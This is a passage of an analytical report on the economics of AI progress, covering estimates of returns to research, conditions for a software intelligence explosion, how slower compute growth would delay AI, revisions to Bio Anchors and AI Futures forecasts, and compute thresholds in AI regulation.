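For each of four other fields, the study had only one average rate of progress, and it measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers. It started with a very wide range of possible values for r in each field and used that one rate to narrow the range. Tadepalli lists several later estimates, including one from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* and two from Ho and Whitfill.

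| Source | Field | Returns to research (r) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
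| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | no central figure | 1–4 |

Most of the central figures are above 1, and Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it. Software seems to have much higher returns than the economy as a whole, where estimates of r are around 0.25 to 0.32. But the highest figure in the table, for SAT solvers, deserves little weight because the study inferred the rate of progress from a two-year doubling time for hardware and a general statement that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

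More generally, estimates based on the number of researchers leave out the growth of experiment compute. Tadepalli reports a calculation by Ho and Whitfill that includes it, in which research inputs grow by about 1.15 a year in logarithms, compared with 0.85 for staff alone. This would lower an estimate based only on staff by about a quarter. Epoch AI likewise notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers explore more complex ideas. If so, some of the returns credited to researchers would disappear once compute stopped growing.

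### How much each new model adds to research

Returns to research matter most for a future in which AI does nearly all the work. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people still do much of it. They multiply three elasticities, each of which measures the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another:

- The returns to research measure how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort.
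- The second elasticity measures how much research effort rises with the capability of the AI systems that researchers use.
- The third measures how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

If the product is above 1, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1%, and progress accelerates by itself.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Multiplying training compute by ten adds about 15 points, and they assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips have each grown about threefold a year. With these figures, the product exceeds 1 if each additional point of capability raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would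 have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining over this period, although it was getting stronger.

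The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. It relies on staff reports of their own productivity, whereas the threshold applies to all research effort, including experiments. If σ is 1 and labour has a weight of one third, making labour four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

However, the average could understate the current gain. If productivity doubled from twice to four times its original level over the last four of the 16 points, the gain over those four would be 19% per point. That would be enough to pass the threshold if it applied to all research effort.

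Other recent evidence shows AI contributing more, but in units that don't fit the formula. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. When Anthropic compared choices about what to do next in research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. Since then, AI has taken over more of Anthropic's research, and newer models have done much better in TasteVal. The average up to Opus 4.8 reflects little of either change.

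The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, and research effort has grown threefold, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. If efficiency has grown only 1.57-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's small models, the threshold rises to 37%. A different estimate of efficiency growth could therefore reverse the result that progress is not yet self-sustaining, without any change in how useful AI is to researchers.

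Passing the threshold might also produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can check results quickly, such as making code run faster on a chip, and less with designing new kinds of network. But code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two.

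### Why capability and efficiency both matter

Tadepalli divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. Research needs every kind of task, and tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't perform hold back research. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. This resembles Baumol's cost disease, in which slowly improving parts of an economy take up a growing share of its costs.

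If only capability improves, the laboratory can use AI for more tasks, but its inference compute supplies no more labour to spread across them. If that compute can supply as much labour as the human staff, research output can't rise above twice what the staff could do alone, even if AI learns to do every task.

An explosion therefore requires two kinds of returns to exceed 1. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour per unit of compute doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks doubles for the same increase in effort.

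Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold, and research staff by 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Half the weight in the estimate of efficiency growth comes from falling inference prices, after removing the effect of better hardware. If research inputs included experiment compute and grew at 1.15 a year, the same efficiency growth would give returns of 0.8.

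Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Longer tasks are rarer, and the calculation implies that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to training compute. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The assumption about long tasks is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, but the central estimate would still be about 1.4 at the lowest value Tadepalli considers for that assumption.

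To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges. The efficiency and capability returns were both above 1 in 49% of draws. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

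The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so Tadepalli stresses that it isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out training and experiment compute. Every draw assumes that AI researchers can improve algorithms without running short of either, so the simulations don't test whether a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion. Adding such a bottleneck could only make the conditions for an explosion harder to meet. On the other hand, Tadepalli treats AI that surpasses the best humans at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency, and acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

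### Limits to parallel research

An explosion driven by larger numbers of AI researchers also requires that they can all work at once. The exponent λ already allows for some duplicated work. At the chess estimate of 0.39, a thousand times as much research effort makes progress about 15 times faster, and a million times as much makes it about 225 times faster. But the formula sets no upper limit on how fast progress can become as effort grows.

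In the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible because some experiments have to wait for others, however many researchers there are. A million researchers would also have to divide up the work and keep learning from one another's results.

Trammell proposes that effective research effort is limited either by the available researchers and compute or by "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let them work at the same time. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. If these methods improve as fast as research inputs grow, the usual conditions for an explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technology being developed, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only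 fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An r above 1 would then no longer be enough to predict an explosion, although an r below 1 would still rule one out with fixed inputs. Economists have barely studied how quickly parallelisation improves, so it is hard to say how much this should lower estimates.

People who expect an explosion can reply that AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than humans, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell agrees that the switch to AI could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, but still expects a limit beyond that. They can also reply that each system could become more intelligent and choose better experiments, which would speed up research without adding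 workers. This second reply seems stronger, because better choices reduce the number of experiments that have to happen one after another.

Teams of AI systems currently have a disadvantage because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train AI systems to think more differently from each other than people do.

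Some early evidence on the effect of extra AI research effort comes from a July 2026 METR test, described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 of labour per 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from one run, and the agents may have stalled because they had used up the ideas they could find, not because they were duplicating work. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, which would separate these explanations.

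### Returns when innovations depend on scale

Estimates of past returns to research also include gains that a laboratory with fixed compute might not repeat. The Transformer became more valuable as training runs grew, so part of the historical rise in efficiency came from increasing compute. Estimates that divide the whole rise by the growth in researchers attribute that part to research alone.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case where capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T also grows. With compute fixed, AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms and still be unable to build a better model.

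The size of the effect on r depends on how much past progress would have happened without growing compute. One of the estimates in Tadepalli's average counts only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. Using that estimate alone would cut the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.1, while leaving it out would raise them to about 1.26. The figure of 0.1 is surely too pessimistic as a forecast, because it excludes most of the gains from better data and post-training, but the comparison shows how much the case for an explosion depends on which kind of progress continues.

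Optimists argue that researchers look for algorithms that suit the compute they expect to have. Laboratories have bought more chips every year, so they have had more reason to look for methods that work best in large runs than to improve small ones. Cunningham and colleagues call a change in that focus "directed technical change". If compute stopped growing, AI researchers could look for ways to get more from a fixed amount of it, as university groups already do, and past returns at fixed compute would understate what they could find.

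The argument is plausible, and it gets some support from the public competition to train a small GPT-2 network faster, where contestants kept improving efficiency at a fixed scale. On a log scale, their yearly rate of improvement was less than half the threefold rate for language models, but the contest involved far fewer people than the leading laboratories employ. It doesn't show how quickly progress would slow if a much larger workforce of AI researchers spent years working with the same amount of compute.

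## Could AI have come fifty years later? Timelines when compute grows slowly

If compute had grown more slowly than it has since 2012, the delay to AI would have depended mainly on whether algorithmic progress slowed too. If algorithms improve independently of compute, today's AI might have arrived about ten years later. If algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, the delay could have been close to fifty years.

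### Progress in proportion to compute

Whitfill and colleagues used METR's time horizons to model what happens when compute growth slows. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, A × C. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε percent, then

growth of horizon = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Next they assume that experiment compute, K, is the only input that limits research. In the law of motion that economists use for research, F then becomes K:

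growth of A = θ × A^(φ − 1) × K^λ

With φ below 1, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, while extra experiment compute makes it easier. The growth rate of A stays steady only when these effects cancel, which happens when

growth of A = r × growth of K

Algorithmic progress tends toward a steady rate of r times the growth rate of compute, where r = λ/(1 − φ) is the returns to research. If algorithms are improving faster than this, easy ideas run out faster than new compute can make up for them, and progress slows. Progress speeds up if they are improving more slowly. At recent rates of compute growth, half of any gap between the actual rate and the steady rate should close within months.

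The last assumption is that training compute and experiment compute both grow in step with a laboratory's total research compute. Substituting into the first equation gives

growth of horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of total compute

So if ε and r are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The evidence that ε is constant is mostly historical. OpenAI's research compute and the horizons of its models both grew at roughly steady exponential rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, which would be a coincidence if ε had been changing. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after correcting for how well each model's size was balanced against the amount of text it was trained on. The largest models gained slightly less than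 the line predicts.

None of this tests the assumption that compute alone limits research. Compute, algorithms and horizons all grew steadily, so the data would look the same if algorithms had improved for reasons unrelated to compute. The assumption also rules out a software intelligence explosion, because extra AI researchers don't speed up research in this model. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts apply only until such an explosion begins, if one does.

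They also modelled research effort as a Cobb–Douglas combination of experiment compute and human labour. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation gives labour a weight of 0.67, which Ho and Whitfill estimated as the weight for compute, but swapping the two weights changes the answer by only a few percentage points. If hiring slows along with chip purchases, the cut is again 50%.

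Whitfill and colleagues estimated the delays using OpenAI's spending projections, as the press reported them in 2025. Those projections imply that the company's compute will grow at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

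The delays grow if additional compute has diminishing returns, as may be the case for the largest Llama and Qwen models. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would then come seven years late instead of two. The projected dates are outdated because horizons have recently doubled about every four months instead of every seven. But the lengths of the delays still show how much a slowdown in compute growth could matter if compute limits progress.

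### The fifty-year calculation

The same reasoning also applies to the past. The calculation below, which is this report's own, estimates when AI would have reached its 2026 level if compute had grown more slowly from 2012, the year of AlexNet.

Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If that rate held until 2026 and algorithms improved threefold a year, an often-quoted estimate for language models, then effective compute grew 12.3-fold a year, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁵-fold over 14 years.

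If compute had doubled only every two years (1.41-fold a year, or 32-fold a decade) while algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would have grown 4.2-fold a year. Growing 1.8 × 10¹⁵-fold would then have taken 24 years, so AI would have reached its 2026 level about ten years late.

If algorithmic progress is proportional to compute growth, both slow by the same factor. Compute growth of 1.41-fold a year is about a quarter as fast as 4.1-fold on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms would have improved only 1.31-fold a year, and the 14 years of progress would have taken 57, a delay of about 43 years. A fifty-year delay would require compute growth of 1.36-fold a year, or a doubling every 27 months.

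| Yearly growth of compute from 2012 | Arrival if algorithms advance regardless | Arrival if algorithms advance in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold (actual) | 2026 | 2026 |
| 1.41-fold | 2036 | 2069 |
| 1.36-fold | 2037 | 2076 |
| None | 2044 | never |

"Never" is only slightly exaggerated, because under the law of motion algorithms would keep improving at an ever slower rate if compute were frozen. Even if λ is only 0.39, the estimate for chess, they would need about 80 million years to supply the whole gain. Algorithmic progress would also have slowed gradually after 2012 rather than dropping immediately to its new rate, which would shorten the 43-year delay by roughly two to five years.

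The two columns also differ in whether they depend on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms advance regardless of compute growth, the ten-year delay shrinks to about six years if they actually improved tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess. It grows to 19 years at the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured in small models. In the proportional column, the rate cancels out.

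As a middle case, suppose research effort is a Cobb–Douglas combination of experiment compute and human research labour, with a weight of two thirds on compute. Experiment compute has grown so much faster than research labour since 2012 that it would have supplied about 82% of the increase in log research effort. If that share of algorithmic progress had slowed with compute and the rest had continued, the delay would have been about 32 years.

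### Spending, dates and scale

Slower chips alone would not have caused delays this long. Most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending rather than better hardware, according to Epoch AI. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that since 2020 training compute has grown fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, which means that compute per dollar has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Compute growth of 1.41-fold a year is therefore roughly what developers would have had if chips had improved as they did but budgets had not risen.

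If chips had instead stopped improving in 2012 while budgets grew as fast as they did, compute would have grown about 2.9-fold a year, and AI would have arrived only two to five years late. However, the largest training runs would by then have cost 11 to 128 times as much as they do today, and investors might have refused to pay. They might also have lost interest earlier, since budgets rose partly because each larger model worked better than the last. A delay of several decades therefore requires both that investment stall and that chips improve no faster than they did.

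The length of the delay also depends on when the slowdown starts. At the slower rate of compute growth, each year of actual progress takes 1.7 years if algorithms advance regardless of compute, and 4.1 years if they advance in proportion to it. If the slowdown had begun in 2020, it would have affected only six years of progress, and the delay would have been about 4 years in the first case and 18 in the second.

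Starting in 2012 may also overstate the effect of a limited chip supply. Epoch AI suggests that researchers in the early 2010s used much less compute than they could have, and that training runs grew quickly as they caught up with existing hardware. Growth at the frontier slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, perhaps because runs had become large enough to need dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, but if it is right, researchers could have kept enlarging their models for several years after 2012 without any new chips.

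Scale-dependent innovations imply a longer delay. The threefold rate includes gains from the Transformer that appeared only because training runs grew, so algorithms could not have advanced at that rate without growth in compute. Forethought estimates that progress at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP is about 1.9-fold a year. With compute frozen in 2012, using that rate raises the delay in the optimistic column from 18 years to about 41.

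### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy ran an experiment that comes close to holding compute fixed. He re-created a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had fewer than 10,000 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

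Karpathy then improved the network with methods from the following 33 years, keeping its size about the same. The original images no longer exist, so he made similar ones from a later collection of digits.

| Version of the network | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 design, re-created | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error to train on | 87 |
| And the AdamW optimiser | 72 |
| And training images shifted by up to a pixel | 43 |
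| And dropout and a newer activation function | 32 |
| And seven times more training data | 24 |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. The changes before the last row cut mistakes by about 60%, but they also needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. Training the original network for longer did not help much. Giving the original network seven times more data, with none of the new methods, reduced its mistakes to 54.

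After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A miniature Transformer for images did worse than the old type of network. Other well-known inventions mainly keep much larger networks stable during training, so they were of little use for one this small. He concluded that further progress in 1989 would eventually have required a bigger computer.

Three decades of ideas therefore produced a better digit reader on 1989 hardware, but nothing with broader abilities. This fits the view that many algorithms help only at scale. But the test was small, with one person trying a handful of known methods on an easy task. Most research in those 33 years had also aimed at larger networks, so the result doesn't show what researchers would have invented if they had spent the whole period trying to get more from small ones. It also doesn't show whether they could have discovered dropout or AdamW without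 the compute to test them.

In a follow-up post, *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy argues that computing infrastructure had limited the field for decades. He writes that AlexNet's design and training method would have been "extremely recognizable" to LeCun in 1989. He gives most of the credit for its success in 2012 to the engineers who had made chips faster and storage larger, and to the people who had built the tools for collecting and labelling millions of pictures. Since he credits data as well as compute, faster chips alone might not have brought AlexNet much earlier.

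### Compute growth before and after 2010

Slow compute growth was normal for most of AI's history. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimated the training compute of more than 100 important systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, close to the pace of Moore's Law, and then about every six months from 2010 to 2022. A separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo, and their compute doubled about every ten months.

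Doubling every 21 months means growing 1.48-fold a year, slightly faster than in the calculation above. If that trend had continued after 2012, the delay would have been about 10 years with independent algorithms and 37 with proportional ones. The early trend is based on only 19 systems, and the doubling time could have been anywhere from 17 to 29 months. In the proportional case, that range gives delays of 26 to 56 years. So if the proportional model is right, the pre-2010 trend could have produced a fifty-year delay.

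The contrast between fields gives that model some support. It predicts that algorithms improve about 1.3-fold a year when compute grows 1.41-fold a year. Koch and colleagues' estimate for mixed-integer solvers works out to about 1.2-fold a year, far below the threefold rate for language models, whose compute grew much faster. Grace likewise found that algorithms in several older fields had improved no faster than hardware.

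But Hernandez and Brown's figure for such solvers is equivalent to 1.9-fold a year. Fields with fast-growing compute also attract more money and researchers, which could account for much of the difference. The comparison makes it hard to believe that algorithms would have improved threefold a year however slowly compute grew, but it can't show that compute was the only cause.

### Would researchers have found another way?

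If compute had been scarce, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that didn't need much of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar argument against forecasts based on compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he expected that if existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, people would probably discover a different approach before then.

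Some of this directed technical change would surely have happened. For example, researchers who couldn't enlarge their models might have collected better training data sooner. Better data seems to have saved more compute than better training recipes did, at least in small models.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gives reasons to doubt that redirected effort would have been enough. He argues that most important innovations in AI software took experiment compute to discover and seem to work only at large scale. If so, researchers short of compute would have struggled to find these innovations and would have gained little from any they did find.

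History before 2010 also suggests that there was no easy way to build advanced AI with little compute. For more than half a century, researchers had little compute and strong reasons to use it sparingly. They tried many other approaches, including programs built from hand-written rules, and none led to anything like current language models. But there were far fewer researchers then, and they had much less money.

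Astral Codex Ten notes that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced neural networks. That doesn't test his argument, because neural networks succeeded before anyone needed a replacement. Researchers might have redirected their effort, which is a good reason to treat 43 years as closer to an upper limit than a best guess for compute that doubles every two years. It is equally reasonable to treat ten years as closer to a lower limit, because some gains depend on scale.

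### Why Bio Anchors predicted a later date

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a report, usually called Bio Anchors, on when an AI system would have an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, using several comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. Bio Anchors then projected how quickly effective compute would grow. The median date for reaching the required amount was around 2050.

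The growth estimate was much too low. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's report and a later version by Tom Davidson estimated that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but newer figures from Epoch AI suggest about 10.7-fold. Both reports assumed that algorithms would improve 30% a year, while the newer figures put the improvement at 200% (threefold). On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error and physical compute for the rest.

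Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved 1.7-fold a year, which was already low, partly because AlexNet's accuracy had become an easy target. Cotra then assumed even slower progress, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the broad abilities of a transformative system. Cotra acknowledged that algorithmic progress had received less thought than any other part of the model.

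A rough calculation shows why this parameter mattered so much. Suppose effective compute had to grow by twelve orders of magnitude from its 2020 level. That would take about 22 years, until 2042, if it grew 3.6-fold a year, but under 12 years, until 2032, if it grew 10.7-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

The predicted system hasn't arrived yet and the threefold rate is uncertain, so the revised date doesn't prove that the method works. Marius Hobbhahn, who reviewed the report two years after it came out, criticised it for using single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and the price of compute. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. A wide range for algorithmic progress would have raised that probability.

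Bio Anchors also projected algorithms and compute as separate trends, as the first column of the table above does. This makes little difference while both keep growing. But if compute growth slowed, the method would still project the same algorithmic progress, so it could greatly underestimate the delay.

### Compute and labour in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, models software progress as depending on coding labour, experiment compute and research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025).

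The model combines coding labour and experiment compute in a CES function with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, which makes them weak complements. Each also has diminishing returns, so ten times as much experiment compute counts as only about 4.5 times as much. The model then multiplies the result by research taste, so a shortage of compute limits the value of extra coders but not of better taste. It assumes that one of the very best human researchers gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a typical researcher.

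The forecasters are very unsure how soon a shortage of compute would hold back AI coders. Their 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold. In 38% of their simulations, improvements in research taste alone are enough to keep progress accelerating after AI takes over research. With the median settings, these improvements are not enough, and each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last.

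An earlier version of the model treated labour as the only input to software progress. The new version adds experiment compute and, with Eli Lifland's settings, moves the arrival of a superhuman AI programmer from January 2027 to December 2031. Adding experiment compute accounts for about one of those five years, and slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for another. Most of the rest comes from expecting less help from AI before it can fully automate coding. Lifland noted that the model doesn't include one way around a shortage of compute, which is that laboratories with abundant AI labour can move to research that needs fewer experiments.

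These forecasts have since become much shorter again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because time horizons were growing faster than expected. By August, his median was November 2027. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the forecasters' medians were still up to two years apart, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that automated coding would arrive after October 2070.

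The November update made a larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%.

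The update's authors all now expect that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These results aren't independent, because several rely on the same report from METR or on Anthropic's account of its own work.

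If METR's estimate is roughly right, the proportional model is wrong to assume that experiment compute is the only input that limits research. In a Cobb–Douglas function with a weight of one third on labour, raising research effort 1.7-fold with the same compute takes almost five times as much effective labour. That is not far above the fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in April. METR's estimate covers only one company, though, and rests partly on judgement about what that company would have achieved without AI.

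### The case for longer timelines

In April 2025, Erdil expected AI to take about 20 years to automate all work that people can do remotely, and gave about a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. His main evidence compared the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, with the wages of remote workers, which he estimated at about $20 trillion a year worldwide. Nvidia's revenue would match those wages in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its past exponential rate. Erdil expected growth to slow well before then, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

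He also thought AI would need an enormous amount of inference compute to do so much work. He assumed AI systems would at first be no better than human brains at turning computation into useful work. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP a second, equivalent to about four million brains by his figures. He estimated that even if spending on chips rose to $10 trillion a year, the world's AI compute would take about two decades to reach ten times that of all human brains.

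Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold within a decade without much new compute. He expected shortages of experiment compute and data to hold back AI researchers, and he doubted that research would be much easier to automate than other remote work. That doubt looks less justified now that AI does a growing share of research at leading laboratories while most remote jobs remain. His argument about experiment compute still holds, because a 1.7-fold acceleration is far below tenfold. His 20-year timeline is also for automating all remote work, which could take much longer than automating AI research.

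There are practical reasons to expect compute growth to slow. According to an estimate in an Epoch AI essay, every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build, and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors also want returns from one expansion before they fund the next. On this estimate, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, five years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

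Epoch AI reports that growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers can expand training runs faster than this for a while by using a larger share of their chips for training, but that leaves less compute for experiments and customers.

Suppose the growth of training compute eventually fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, overall progress would slow to about 74% of its former pace. In the proportional model, the pace would fall to 57%. An AI-driven acceleration of 1.7-fold would roughly cancel even the larger slowdown, if it lasted once experiment compute became scarcer.

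## What this means for regulating compute

Governments that want to influence how AI develops have few physical things to regulate. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a finished model in minutes, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Chips are easier to track because inspectors can count them and only a handful of companies can design or manufacture the best ones. The largest models need tens of thousands of chips, often at one site, and large sites are hard to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated a Chinese data centre's computing capacity partly from satellite images.

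### Thresholds and how they wear away

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as notifying the European Commission and taking steps to keep the model safe and secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ FLOP as a guide to whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

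Training compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before a run begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. But capable models can fall below a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is below the EU threshold, although it is as capable as Llama 3 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and is well above it.

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in log 10 / log g years. The table shows this decline for a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today.

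| Yearly algorithmic progress | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 10²⁰ |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4 × 10²² |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Researchers have published estimates close to each of the three rates. The Commission can change the EU threshold and is expected to adjust it for algorithmic improvements, according to a recital to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But a regulator who wanted to keep covering the same capability would not know whether to lower the threshold about eightfold or 100,000-fold over five years.

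The regulator would also have to decide whether the threshold should cover a fixed level of capability or only the few largest developers. The first would require lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, and the second would require raising it as training runs grow, which they have done about fivefold a year. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, matching today's 10²⁵-FLOP models would take only 10²³ FLOP in a little over four years. By then, the largest runs would have grown more than 800-fold if the trend continued.

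Distillation and reasoning cause further problems. The recital's total includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, but the recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the model that wrote the data. The New York legislature tried to close this gap in the RAISE Act. As first passed in 2025, the act also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. No training threshold counts the inference compute that a reasoning model uses to answer a question.

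These problems make a threshold a poor measure of danger, but it can still be a good way to choose which models to test. The AI Act partly accounts for these problems, since the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent.

### Who gains from better algorithms

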